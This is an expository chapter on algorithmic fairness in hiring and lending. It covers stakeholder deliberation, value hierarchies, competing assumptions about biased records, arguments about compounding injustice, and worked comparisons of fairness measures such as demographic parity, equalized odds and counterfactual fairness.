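Asking which algorithm is fairest can also obscure whether people want an algorithm at all. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) described decisions on health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages to 777 people in the United States. Participants significantly preferred human decisions in three of the four cases, partly because they valued human judgement and attention to context.

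These surveys show more about where people disagree than about which measure a designer should use. They also leave out most of the world. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, of which 23 came from the United States alone, five from Britain, the Netherlands or Germany, and one each from South Korea and China. The other nine covered several countries or did not name one.

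### Learning morality from crowd answers

Delphi, a 2021 system, took the survey approach much further. Its developers assembled about 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations, mostly from American crowd workers, and trained a language model to predict them. A user could describe a new situation and receive a verdict such as "it's rude". Human evaluators agreed with about 92% of its answers.

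That figure measures agreement with people much like those who supplied the training data, so an answer reflecting a prejudice that both groups share would count as correct. The developers therefore also tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, by asking it whether people of many identities should have each right. It answered wrongly in 1.3% of cases. The errors most often affected poor and homeless people and people from places such as North Korea and the Middle East.

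Critics object that a system like this averages opinion and presents the result as a moral judgement. Suppose 55 of 100 people find it acceptable to reject applicants with long gaps in employment, and 45 do not. If the system gives only one verdict, it will be "acceptable", and the user will not learn that opinion is almost evenly split. If most of the 45 have taken such gaps to care for someone, the verdict also overrides the people with the most at stake. Reporting the split would inform the user but would not give those people's views any more weight. The developers suggested combining learned judgements with principles imposed from above.

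### Deliberating with the people affected

People may change their view of what is fair after discussing it. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) draws on participants who were mainly from Denmark and had dealt with one recruitment agency. After considering hypothetical lists of candidates and how to judge them, the participants put more emphasis on fairness between groups, especially by gender and age. The paper matches these concerns to measures including conditional demographic disparity, which compares groups after dividing candidates by a relevant factor such as qualifications.

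A survey would have recorded only the first answers. The later answers rest on more thought, although the researchers' choice of lists may have influenced the change. Deliberation can also lead people to agree on a rule while disagreeing about its justification, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. For example, an employer who cares only about talent and a campaigner who wants more women engineers can agree that membership of a women's association should not lower an applicant's score.

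The main drawbacks are that few people can take part and some have more influence than others. Aizenberg and van den Hoven warn that participants may fall silent or be silenced, and advise organisers to pause when this happens. The IEEE requires that the norms designers identify represent vulnerable and underrepresented groups as well as the dominant one. It recommends that researchers from several disciplines use several methods to study both spoken and unspoken norms.

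### From a value to a testable requirement

Value Sensitive Design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing in the 1980s, is a method for building moral values into technology. Designers go back and forth between conceptual work on who is affected and what their values mean, empirical work on what those people need and think, and technical work on designs that support the values. Design for Values is an umbrella term for this and similar methods.

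A central tool is the values hierarchy, which links a value to norms and those norms to design requirements. In an example from IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, the value of autonomy leads to the norm of not steering users' decisions, which leads to the requirement of always showing them the available options.

For a hiring algorithm, the first step is to list the people involved. Recruiters and applicants are direct stakeholders because they use or deal with the system, while applicants' families are indirect ones. Suppose these people choose equality as a value. The next step is to settle what it means, since Van de Poel points out that different conceptions of a value lead to different designs. Here it could mean that people equally able to do the job have equal chances. The group then derives norms from that conception, and turns each norm into a requirement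 that the system can fail:

| Norm | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Capable women and men should have the same chance of an interview | Their false negative rates differ by at most 5 percentage points | Give a sample of applicants, including some the algorithm rejected, a work test marked without names |
| Parental leave should not count against anyone | A year's leave changes the score by at most 1 point in 100 | Score pairs of applications that differ only in the leave |
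| Applicants should be able to correct mistakes | A reviewer who can reverse the decision replies within 14 days | Submit appeals about known mistakes and time the replies |

Anyone can also read the table from right to left to see what each item is for. The reviewer has a deadline so that mistakes get corrected, and the corrections are there to give applicants equal chances. But nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. Equality does not imply a limit of 5 points rather than 3, so the group has to argue for the number. It also has to set a sample size. If the false negative rate were really 20% for both sexes, a test with 400 capable applicants of each sex would still show a gap above 5 points by chance about once in 13 tries, compared with about once in 200 with 1,000 of each.

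If equality instead meant that women and men should receive interviews at the same rate, the requirement would be demographic parity. The algorithm in the first section's table, which rejected 20% of qualified applicants in both groups but selected 50% of group A and 35% of group B, would pass the false negative test but fail demographic parity.

Values can also conflict. Comparing women and men requires knowing applicants' sex, which some may consider private. Van de Poel suggests looking for another adequate interpretation of one of the values. If privacy means secrecy, the company should not collect this information, but if it means control over information, applicants can volunteer their sex for testing only, and the company can keep it from recruiters. Other options are to set a minimum standard for each value or to invent a design that avoids the conflict. If no option satisfies an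 important norm, Aizenberg and van den Hoven conclude that the organisation should not introduce the system.

There is little evidence yet that such methods produce fairer algorithms. In *Towards Engineering AI Software for Fairness*, Lazo (2020) divided fairness into 36 norms covering outcomes, procedures, information and interpersonal treatment. Twelve people tried a prototype of the resulting method on a hypothetical loan system. They found it useful, especially for reflection, but wrote fewer than four requirements each on average. The experiment did not measure the method's effect on real decisions.

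### Whose values prevail

A values hierarchy organises a disagreement but does not settle it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven themselves leave open who chooses the stakeholders, how to tell whether those stakeholders agree, and who decides when they have been consulted enough. The IEEE 7000 standard (IEEE, 2021) describes how organisations can identify and rank ethical values with "selected stakeholders" and trace those values into a design, so its results will depend on who selects the stakeholders.

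In hiring, the employer commissions the system and pays for the consultation, which it can end. Rejected applicants seldom know one another, and future applicants cannot take part in it. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may therefore reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and still be morally unacceptable. The value dams and flows technique offers some protection by including features that most stakeholders want and avoiding those that some strongly oppose. But it also lets the employer block features, and it gives no say to anyone who was not invited.

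Defenders of these methods can reply that every design favours somebody's values, and that a written hierarchy at least lets outsiders see and challenge the choice. This is an advantage over an undocumented decision by programmers, but outsiders may still be unable to change the decision. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, opposed a fraud-detection algorithm that the city then piloted anyway.

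Before consulting anyone, an organisation should decide who will make the final decision and which objections would stop the project. For hiring, a panel with equal numbers of managers and applicants' representatives could set the norms within the limits of law and human rights. Experts could explain the consequences to the panel, and a survey could show whether its views are unusual. The company could publish the panel's reasons along with any dissent. Because norms change, the IEEE wants designers to keep revising them openly and in consultation with the community. If managers later want to raise the permitted gap from 5 points to 8, they should need the panel's consent.

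## Deciding whether to keep or correct the pattern in the data

A panel that sets the norms for a hiring algorithm may agree that people equally able to do the job should have equal chances, and still disagree about what the company's records show. In the first section's example, the records list 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group A as qualified, but only 250 of the 1,000 in group B. One panel member may accept these figures as accurate. Another may distrust the managers who kept the records, and another may trust the records but blame the underfunded schools that B's applicants attended for the gap. The designer has to know which of them is right, because whether the algorithm should keep the gap or correct it depends on where the gap came from.

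### Truth, records and decisions

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) offers a model that helps to separate these disagreements. A person's true attributes are what an organisation would base its decision on if it could see them, such as how well an applicant knows the job. The organisation can only measure observed features, such as years of experience, which an algorithm turns into decisions. Friedler and colleagues call the process fair if any two people with similar true attributes receive similar decisions. Nobody can check this directly because the true attributes can't be seen, so a designer has to assume something about them.

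One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get". It holds that the records compare people correctly, or more exactly that, for every pair of people p and q,

|true distance(p, q) − observed distance(p, q)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. A college that trusts exam scores to show which applicants are abler is making this assumption.

The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the true attributes have almost the same distribution in every group. Under this assumption, if the records show a gap between groups, measurement must have distorted comparisons between groups more than comparisons within them. Friedler and colleagues call this structural bias. They cite research finding that verbal questions in the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of those students' ability.

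Both assumptions can be true only if the records show no gap between the groups. Here the recorded base rates are 50% and 25%, so at least one assumption is false, but the designer can't tell which from the records. If 500 people in B were qualified and managers had overlooked half of them, the 2,000 files could look exactly as they do now. Collecting more files of the same kind would only make the 25% estimate more precise. A work test would provide new evidence, but using its results means assuming that the test measures ability equally well in both groups. The designer always has to assume something, but some assumptions are much better supported than others. For example, if half of B's applicants passed a work test marked without names, it would be hard to keep trusting the managers' judgments.

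Whether to keep or correct the pattern also depends on which attributes the organisation cares about, and at what point in a person's life. A college might want to admit the students who are best prepared today or those who had the most potential at birth. The same exam results could measure preparation well but potential poorly.

### From an assumption to a fairness measure

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, work out which fairness measure suits each assumption. Write T = 1 if a person is truly qualified and D = 1 if the algorithm selects them. The algorithm amplifies disparity if

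|P(D = 1 | A) − P(D = 1 | B)| > |P(T = 1 | A) − P(T = 1 | B)|,

which means that the gap in selection is larger than the gap in true qualifications. A good measure should fail every algorithm that amplifies disparity, but it should pass an algorithm that predicts the truth perfectly.

If the groups are truly equal, any gap in selection is amplification, so the appropriate measure is demographic parity, or equal selection rates. If the records are accurate, the appropriate measure is equalized odds, or equal error rates. Under equalized odds, the selection gap equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the shares of qualified and unqualified people selected, so it can never exceed the gap in base rates. The first section's algorithm selected 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones. With a 25-point gap in base rates, its selection gap is 25 × (0.8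 − 0.2) = 15 percentage points.

Predictive parity sets no such limit. It requires the share of selected people who are qualified to be the same in each group, and Yeom and Tschantz also require this for rejected people. Suppose an algorithm selects 600 people from A, of whom 420 are qualified, and 100 from B, of whom 70 are. In both groups, 70% of those selected and 20% of those rejected are qualified, so the algorithm passes, even though its selection gap of 50 points is twice the gap in the records.

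Equalized odds depends on the accuracy of the recorded labels. It is a bias-preserving measure, meaning that an algorithm that reproduces those labels perfectly will always satisfy it, even if some of them are wrong.

### Three explanations for the same records

The gap in the example could be innocent, false or unjust. An innocent gap is real and did not result from wronging anyone. A false gap exists only in the records, because managers listed 250 qualified people in B as unqualified. An unjust gap is also real, but past injustice caused it. The table shows what happens in each case if an algorithm reproduces the records perfectly.

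| | Innocent gap | False gap | Unjust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as qualified in B | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Truly qualified in B | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Qualified people in B rejected | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| False negative rate in B, according to the records | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| True false negative rate in B | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Suppose the gap is innocent because group B consists of applicants under 25 and the job needs a licence that takes years to earn. The designer should check that the job really needs the licence, then keep the pattern and aim for accurate predictions with equal error rates. Demographic parity would limit accuracy here. Yeom and Tschantz prove that when the groups truly differ, no algorithm with equal selection rates can have an average accuracy across the two groups above 1 − ½ × (true gap), which is 87.5% here. The company could select 500 people from each group, including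 250 from B without a licence. It could select 250 from each and reject 250 licensed people in A, or select 375 from each and make 125 mistakes of each kind. All three options misjudge at least 250 of the 2,000 applicants.

If the gap is false, correcting it makes the algorithm more accurate. But equal selection rates are not enough, because they determine how many people the company selects from B without identifying who is qualified. Suppose the company takes the 250 people in B with good records and adds 250 at random from the other 750. About 83 of those it adds will be qualified, and 167 qualified people in B will miss out. If the managers marked everyone in B down by the same amount, the ranking within B is still correct and the company can take the top 500. Otherwise it needs better labels, for example from a work test given to a sample of applicants.

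In practice, a recorded gap is often only partly true. Yeom and Tschantz call the true fraction of the recorded gap α, and allow a selection gap of at most α times the recorded one. If managers misrecorded 100 people in B instead of 250, B's true base rate is 35%, the true gap is 15 of the recorded 25 points, and α is 0.6. The first section's algorithm has a selection gap of 15 points, so it just passes. But as that section showed, it rejects a larger share of the capable people in B than in A, so a designer also needs to check the error rates against a better label. Yeom and Tschantz want social research and public debate to determine α, because it can't be calculated from the records.

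An unjust gap is the hardest to deal with. Suppose that B's applicants attended schools that the state had underfunded, so only 250 of them can do the job. Better records would not change this number. Friedler and colleagues allow a designer to treat the groups as if they were equal, on the grounds that people should not lose out because of circumstances they couldn't control. In their mathematics this is the same as assuming that the groups really are equal. But the extra 250 people whom the company selects from B could all do the job if the gap were false and the company found the right ones, whereas none of them can do it yet if the gap is unjust.

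The choice therefore depends largely on what the company is selecting people for. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer, who thinks that people disagree about when in life society should stop equalising opportunities and start holding individuals responsible for their own efforts. Most people would place an apprenticeship that teaches the job before that point and a post as a surgeon after it.

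### Whether past injustice is a reason to correct

In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2017) revives an early argument on this question from a 1969 case in which a US court stopped a paper company from using a seniority system that kept African American workers out of better-paid jobs. The records of years of service were accurate, so the problem was how the company used them.

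Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, applies the argument to algorithms. She claims that there is a moral reason not to make a decision that will compound an earlier injustice. A decision compounds an injustice if it deepens the harm the injustice did and the decision-maker's reason for it is the injustice or one of its direct effects. In one of her examples, a life insurer charges Amy more because her partner abused her, which raises her risk of dying. In another, an employer turns down Aliyah because she lacks skills that her underfunded school failed to teach. The employer chose which skills to demand and how much weight to give them, although it did not run the school.

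Giving the algorithm different data may not help. Hellman imagines a man named Darnell, whose income is low because employers discriminated against him. A lender stops using income and predicts repayment from credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may have affected all three, leaving Darnell still at a disadvantage. Hellman recommends explicitly instructing the algorithm to look for features that predict repayment equally well but exclude fewer people from disadvantaged groups.

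Hellman thinks other reasons can outweigh this one. For example, someone may leave an abusive partner even if the partner's behaviour results from abuse he suffered. In Amy's case, Hellman thinks the reason is strong enough that the insurer should spread the cost over all its customers. An insurer that did this alone might lose business to competitors, so a law may be necessary. She cites a count of 42 US states that ban at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. In hiring, she accepts that the principle may help only candidates who are slightly behind their competitors. In the example, it would favour someone in B who just misses the threshold, but it would not require the company to hire all 250 people who can't do the job.

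In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) focuses on the future rather than the past, arguing that inequality does special damage when it follows a visible trait such as race. When employers guess from the trait that people lack certain skills, those people have less reason to acquire them, and the guess becomes true. Segregation concentrates poverty in the same neighbourhoods and social networks, and stigma then makes others see the result as normal. An algorithm that accurately picks the best performers will reproduce the pattern, because disadvantage makes people perform worse on average.

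Real algorithms are likely to do more damage than perfect ones. A person from a disadvantaged group who would excel at the job often has less in common with people who succeeded in the past than other strong candidates do, so the algorithm rates that person lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar complaint, which the philosopher David Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness", that reliable borrowers in poor neighbourhoods struggle to show that they differ from their neighbours.

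The two arguments apply differently to a minimum height requirement for prison guards, which women successfully challenged in the US Supreme Court. Women's shorter height is not the result of an injustice, so the requirement does not compound one, as Hellman accepts. Eidelson can still object to it because it keeps women out of jobs.

Eidelson also doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. He thinks a simpler principle explains much of Amy's case, namely that one should avoid making things worse for people who are already badly off through no fault of their own. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020), accepts that many of Hellman's cases involve some wrong but is sceptical of a duty not to compound injustice. Hellman concedes that there may also be a reason not to compound misfortune, such as growing up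 in a family of criminals. This makes her view more humane but less distinctive, because it then depends less on whether anyone committed an injustice.

Her argument also seems to require knowing why each applicant lacks a skill. She replies that people always have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason to correct for a missing skill is stronger the more likely it is that injustice caused it. That is a fair reply for an employer looking at one application, but an algorithm that scores thousands of people would have to correct for the average history of a group, which will help some people the injustice never affected.

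Eidelson's argument has the opposite weakness, because it gives Darnell no complaint of his own. He gets help only because his success would weaken a harmful pattern, and someone equally poor outside the group gets no help. Eidelson accepts this, although he thinks discrimination often wrongs individuals in other ways. His argument also depends on a prediction that correction will weaken the pattern, which a single employer could almost never verify.

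Eidelson's argument is easier for a designer to apply because it depends on facts about groups as they are now. Hellman's argument better explains why a rejected person may feel wronged. Both support giving up some accuracy when a gap is unjust, but neither determines how much. They can lead to different conclusions about a gap with an innocent cause. Eidelson's argument would still favour correction if the gap followed racial lines and contributed to stereotypes and segregation. It would give little reason for correction in the case of applicants under 25, because they will age out of the disadvantaged group.

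### The case against correction

The simplest objection to correcting the pattern is that less accurate decisions harm someone. If an unqualified person gets a job as a pilot, the passengers bear the risk. Some philosophers go further and treat accuracy as part of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benjamin Eva finds it unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is in fact riskier, and Brian Hedden wants a score to be equally good evidence for everyone. If a company adds ten points to every score in group B, a score of 60 no longer means the same in both groups. This is a good objection when the gap between the groups is real, but the same concern for accuracy is a reason to correct a false gap.

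Correction can also make some people worse off without helping anybody. At the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, Sune Holm discussed this "levelling down" objection to the equal opportunity measure. It also applies to demographic parity. A company that selects 250 people from each group achieves parity by rejecting 250 qualified people in A, and nobody in B gains a place. Designers should rule out such solutions from the start.

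When places are scarce, correcting a real gap between groups takes places from particular people. Suppose the company has 750 places, exactly enough for everyone who is qualified. If it gives 375 to each group, 125 qualified people in A lose their places to 125 unqualified people in B. Friedler and colleagues accept that this discriminates against A if the groups truly differ. The qualified applicants who are rejected may have had nothing to do with the injustice that held B back, and may have had hard lives themselves.

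Researchers often describe such cases as a conflict between group fairness, which compares statistics across groups, and individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two conflict less than they seem to. Individual fairness requires someone to decide who counts as similar. If a college concludes that adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by 100 points, it can treat a score of 1500 from that group as similar to 1600 from another. Applying individual fairness to these adjusted scores leads to much the same admissions as a group measure such as demographic parity. If the college thinks instead that the gap in scores reflects people's own choices, it can compare raw scores, or use a group measure such as calibration, which doesn't require closing the gap.

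Binns thinks the real conflict is between the two beliefs about the gap. A rejected applicant with 1550 can complain that the college treated a weaker candidate better only if he disputes that adversity lowered the other candidate's score by 100 points. This argument is convincing when the scores understate what people can do, but less so for an unjust gap, where the applicant with 1500 may really be less prepared. The rejected applicant could then agree about the cause of the gap and still ask why he should be the one to lose a place because of it. The average also hides differences within the group, so a student from a rich family may receive 100 points for adversity she never faced.

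In Binns's example of a bank, women have worse repayment records than men, partly because clerks were more lenient about men's deadlines and partly because more women are single parents with unpredictable expenses. Binns would let the bank adjust for both. Adjusting for the clerks' leniency allows it to identify women who are as reliable as the men, but adjusting for the expenses may lead it to approve loans that some women will struggle to repay.

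The bank may also lack the right to decide, because judging which disadvantages people chose and which society imposed on them is political, and nobody elected the bank. Binns suggests that this doubt should lead some organisations to conclude that they can't use machine learning at all. But lacking a mandate isn't a reason to leave the gap alone, because keeping the pattern also rests on a contestable belief about its cause. The sensible response is to put the choice to a panel like the one in the previous section, and to publish the assumption behind it along with the evidence. The law limits what the panel may choose, and draws its own distinction between formal and substantive equality. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), for example, the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had thrown out the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in the scores.

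Finally, correction may hurt the people it is meant to help. Eidelson acknowledges that if a bank relaxes its lending criteria, some new borrowers may go bankrupt and end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. In that case, his argument would favour the original criteria. He sees the same danger in hiring and education. When an organisation puts people where they are visibly less prepared than their peers, it can demoralise them and confirm the stereotype that the policy was meant to break.

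This danger is greatest when an organisation changes only its decisions. Binns warns against adjusting a model while leaving the cause of the gap in place, as do Yeom and Tschantz. If B's applicants lack a skill because their schools never taught it, the company could select some of them for paid training and reassess them afterwards. If the training works, more of them will be able to do the job, and the company can select them without lowering its standard.

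## Choosing a measure of fairness

Once a panel has decided whether to keep or correct the gap in its records, it needs to check that the algorithm follows that decision, and it can use a fairness measure to do this. Researchers have proposed dozens of these measures, most of which compare selection rates, error rates or the reliability of predictions across groups.

In the formulas below, D = 1 means the algorithm selects a person, Y = 1 means the records list them as qualified, and A and B are the two groups. The example uses the algorithm from the first section, which selected 400 qualified and 100 unqualified people from group A, and 200 qualified and 150 unqualified people from group B.

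### Comparing selection rates

Demographic parity means equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B).

The algorithm fails this measure, with rates of 50% and 35%. Wrong labels cannot distort the measure because it does not use them, but it also does not show whether the company chose the right people. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that a company may select qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other because it has little data on the second.

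Conditional demographic parity compares only people who are alike in some factor C that the designer considers a legitimate basis for the decision:

P(D = 1 | C = c, A) = P(D = 1 | C = c, B) for every value c.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people in A and 300 of the 1,000 in B hold a professional certificate, and the algorithm selects 70% of certificate holders and 20% of everyone else in both groups. It selects 420 + 80 = 500 people from A and 210 + 140 = 350 from B. The gap is still 15 percentage points, but the algorithm now passes because its selection rates are the same in both groups once certificates are taken into account. If the job requires the certificate, the certificate explains the gap well. If it doesn't, the company has only hidden the gap. The company couldn't hide the gap with a factor that is equally common in both groups, because the average gap across the factor's values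 would still be 15 points.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) proposes a related figure, conditional demographic disparity, as standard evidence in European discrimination cases. It compares a group's share of the rejections with its share of the selections. Overall, group B accounts for 650 of the 1,150 rejections (57%) and 350 of the 850 selections (41%), a disparity of about 15 points. Among certificate holders, B accounts for a third of each, so the disparity disappears. Wachter and her colleagues want courts to interpret such figures case by case, because a limit fixed in code would leave that judgement to developers.

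*Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) found that the conditional and unconditional measures can also give conflicting results on real data, in this case records on COMPAS, the US tool for predicting reoffending. The same study found that training an algorithm to meet demographic parity can make its decisions fairer than the labels it learned from.

### Comparing errors and predictions

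Equal opportunity compares selection rates among qualified people only:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B).

The algorithm passes, with 400/500 and 200/250, or 80% in both groups. This is the same as requiring equal false negative rates, which are 20% here. Equalized odds adds the matching condition for false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B).

The algorithm passes this too, since the rate is 20% in both groups (100/500 and 150/750). Hardt, Price and Srebro, who introduced both measures, argue that equalized odds places the burden of poor predictions on the organisation. An algorithm that works well only for the majority fails this measure, which gives the organisation a reason to collect better data on everyone else.

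Predictive parity starts from the people selected and asks how many of them are qualified:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B).

The algorithm fails predictive parity here because 400 of the 500 applicants selected from group A are qualified (80%), compared with 200 of the 350 selected from group B (57%). Group B has more unqualified applicants, so the same error rates produce more wrong selections. When base rates differ, no algorithm that makes some correct and some wrong selections can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. The next section covers this conflict.

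Calibration applies to scores. Among people with a score of r, the share who are qualified must equal r in each group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, B) = r.

Suppose the algorithm gave a score of 0.8 to everyone it selected and 0.2 to everyone it rejected. These scores are calibrated in group A, where 80% of the selected and 20% of the rejected applicants are qualified. In group B the shares are 57% and 8%, so the scores are too high.

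Calibration alone guarantees little. A company could give everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B a score of 0.25. The scores match the groups' base rates, so they are perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.4 would select everyone in A and nobody in B. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes calibration as a sanity check. If the features reveal people's groups, ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores anyway.

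Apart from the conditional measures, all the measures so far can be computed from people's groups, labels and scores or decisions. Hardt and colleagues prove that no such measure can always distinguish situations in which the numbers have different causes, even when one situation seems fair and the other does not. The next two measures use more information but also require more assumptions.

### Comparing similar people

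Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, express individual fairness, or similar treatment for similar people, as a formula. Write d(x, y) for how different two applicants are with respect to the job, from 0 to 1, and p(x) for the chance that the algorithm selects applicant x. For a decision to select or reject, their condition becomes

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of applicants.

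If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points. An ordinary threshold breaks this rule, because someone just above it is certain to be selected and someone just below it has no chance. To follow the rule, the company would need a weighted lottery. *Relative notions of fairness* argues that lotteries are easier to justify in hiring and lending than in pretrial detention, because an unlucky applicant can try elsewhere. A lender can also avoid a sharp cut-off by charging riskier borrowers more interest instead of refusing them.

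Someone has to supply the distances. Ideally, they would reflect how similar people truly are, but Dwork and colleagues expect to have only society's best approximation. They want the distances to be public and open to revision, and imagine that a regulator might impose them or a civil rights organisation might propose them. They acknowledge that justifying access to the distances is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions Ilvento's alternative, which includes a human arbiter.

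The distances also determine how far the measure allows the groups' selection rates to differ. Suppose the panel sets a distance of 0 between people with the same recorded qualification and 1 between qualified and unqualified people. Since the base rates are 25 points apart, an individually fair algorithm can have selection rates that differ by up to 25 points. If the panel believes that managers underrated group B, it can place some of B's "unqualified" applicants closer to the qualified ones, which shrinks the allowed gap. Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness guarantees roughly equal selection rates only if the two groups are close together on the chosen distances.

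### Comparing a person with their counterfactual

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), compares a decision with the one the same person would have received with a different protected trait. Write S for the trait, X for the other features, and D(S←s′) for the decision if the trait had been s′. For someone with trait s and features x, the condition is

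P(D(S←s) = 1 | X = x, S = s) = P(D(S←s′) = 1 | X = x, S = s).

Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the designer needs a causal model. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) describes such a model as a set of observed variables, unobserved background variables, and equations for how the variables affect one another.

Suppose a designer believes that expectations about childcare reduce each woman's work experience by two years. In the designer's model, a man's experience is X = U and a woman's is X = U − 2, where U is the experience the person would have had without those expectations. Consider a woman with five years' experience who applies for a job that requires six. The designer works out from her record that U is 7. Changing her sex in the model gives her seven years' experience, so she would have qualified as a man. The rule is therefore counterfactually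 unfair, even though it never uses sex. Changing only the sex on her application form would not have revealed this, because her experience would have stayed at five years. A rule based on U would be counterfactually fair, because changing her sex leaves U the same.

The result depends on the assumed two years. If the real effect is one year, a rule based on U gives women too much credit. Several causal models may fit the records equally well, and *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) notes that choosing one requires additional knowledge, such as expert insight. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), by the group that introduced the measure, argues that causal models make assumptions about how unfairness arises explicit and open to criticism. This is an advantage because a demand for equal selection rates can rest on the same assumptions without anyone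 stating them. However, correcting for the cause of an unjust gap does not give the applicant the experience she lacks.

If U has the same distribution among women and men, a rule based on U selects them at equal rates, so it satisfies demographic parity as well as counterfactual fairness. Researchers disagree about how much the two measures overlap, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the view that they are the same. For example, a company that selects the most experienced half of the men and the least experienced half of the women satisfies demographic parity but not counterfactual fairness, because many of those women would have been rejected if they had been men.

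### Measures that accept the labels

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a fairness measure bias-preserving if a perfect predictor of the labels always passes it, as with equalized odds, and bias-transforming if such a predictor can fail it.

In the example, a perfect predictor of the labels selects the 500 people in A and the 250 in B whom the records list as qualified:

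| Measure | What it compares | Original algorithm (A / B) | Perfect predictor (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share selected | 50% / 35%, fails | 50% / 25%, fails |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified people selected | 80% / 80%, passes | 100% / 100%, passes |
| Equalized odds | As above, plus share of unqualified people selected | 20% / 20%, passes | 0% / 0%, passes |
| Predictive parity | Share of selected people who are qualified | 80% / 57%, fails | 100% / 100%, passes |

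The perfect predictor widens the selection gap from 15 to 25 points, yet it passes one more measure than the original algorithm. It would also pass calibration if it gave scores of 1 and 0.

Wachter and colleagues applied the test to 20 measures from a 2018 review and classed 13 as bias-preserving. A perfect predictor always satisfies eleven of these, including calibration and all the error-rate measures. It satisfies the other two, one of which forbids using the protected trait, only if perfect prediction is possible without the trait. The seven bias-transforming measures are demographic parity, conditional demographic parity, individual fairness, counterfactual fairness and three other causal measures.

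They base their argument on the fact that equalized odds is a form of conditional demographic parity in which the label serves as the factor C. Anyone who adopts it therefore accepts the label as a legitimate reason to treat groups differently. That may be reasonable when the label is whether someone repaid a loan, but it is harder to defend when the label is whether a manager once hired them. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) also criticize equalized odds and related criteria, calling them "ultimately misleading" in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*.

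Wachter and colleagues illustrate the danger with the algorithm that England's exam regulator used in 2020, when the pandemic prevented pupils from sitting their A-levels. It fitted each school's grades to the school's past results, which limited the grades of strong pupils at schools that had done badly before. This disproportionately affected Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils. The algorithm would have looked reliable if judged only by how well it reproduced historical trends. After a public outcry, the authorities raised grades in line with teachers' predictions, but this did not address the inequalities behind the schools' earlier results.

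### Limits of the classification

Wachter and colleagues do not claim that bias-transforming measures are always better. They share Eidelson's concern that a bank that loosens its lending to achieve demographic parity can bankrupt the borrowers it means to help. Developers can also choose a factor C that makes a disparity disappear, as the certificate did. Wachter and colleagues recommend publishing the chosen factors with the results so that outsiders can challenge them, though this helps only if someone has the time and standing to do it.

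Error-rate measures also have a practical problem. Once the system is in use, the company learns how the people it hired perform, which is enough to check predictive parity. But it cannot calculate a false negative rate, because it doesn't know how the people it rejected would have performed. A bank similarly has no repayment records for the people it refused. Wachter and colleagues conclude that accepting some applicants at random would often be the only way to get this information, but few banks would make loans they expect to lose in order to get it. In the example, the company could give a trial to one in ten of the applicants it rejected, or 50 people in A and 65 in B. On average it would find 10 qualified people in A and 5 in B, and could estimate that it had missed 100 in A and 50 in B.

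Hardt and colleagues take the opposite view of the property that defines bias-preserving measures, which is that a perfect predictor always passes. They consider this a virtue of equalized odds, and write that such a predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory" because it represents the actual outcome. Much of this disagreement is about what the labels record. Hardt and colleagues have in mind outcomes such as loan defaults, whereas Wachter and colleagues are thinking of past decisions, or of outcomes that past injustice has shaped. Hardt and colleagues are right when the gap between groups is innocent, but not when the labels show a false gap.

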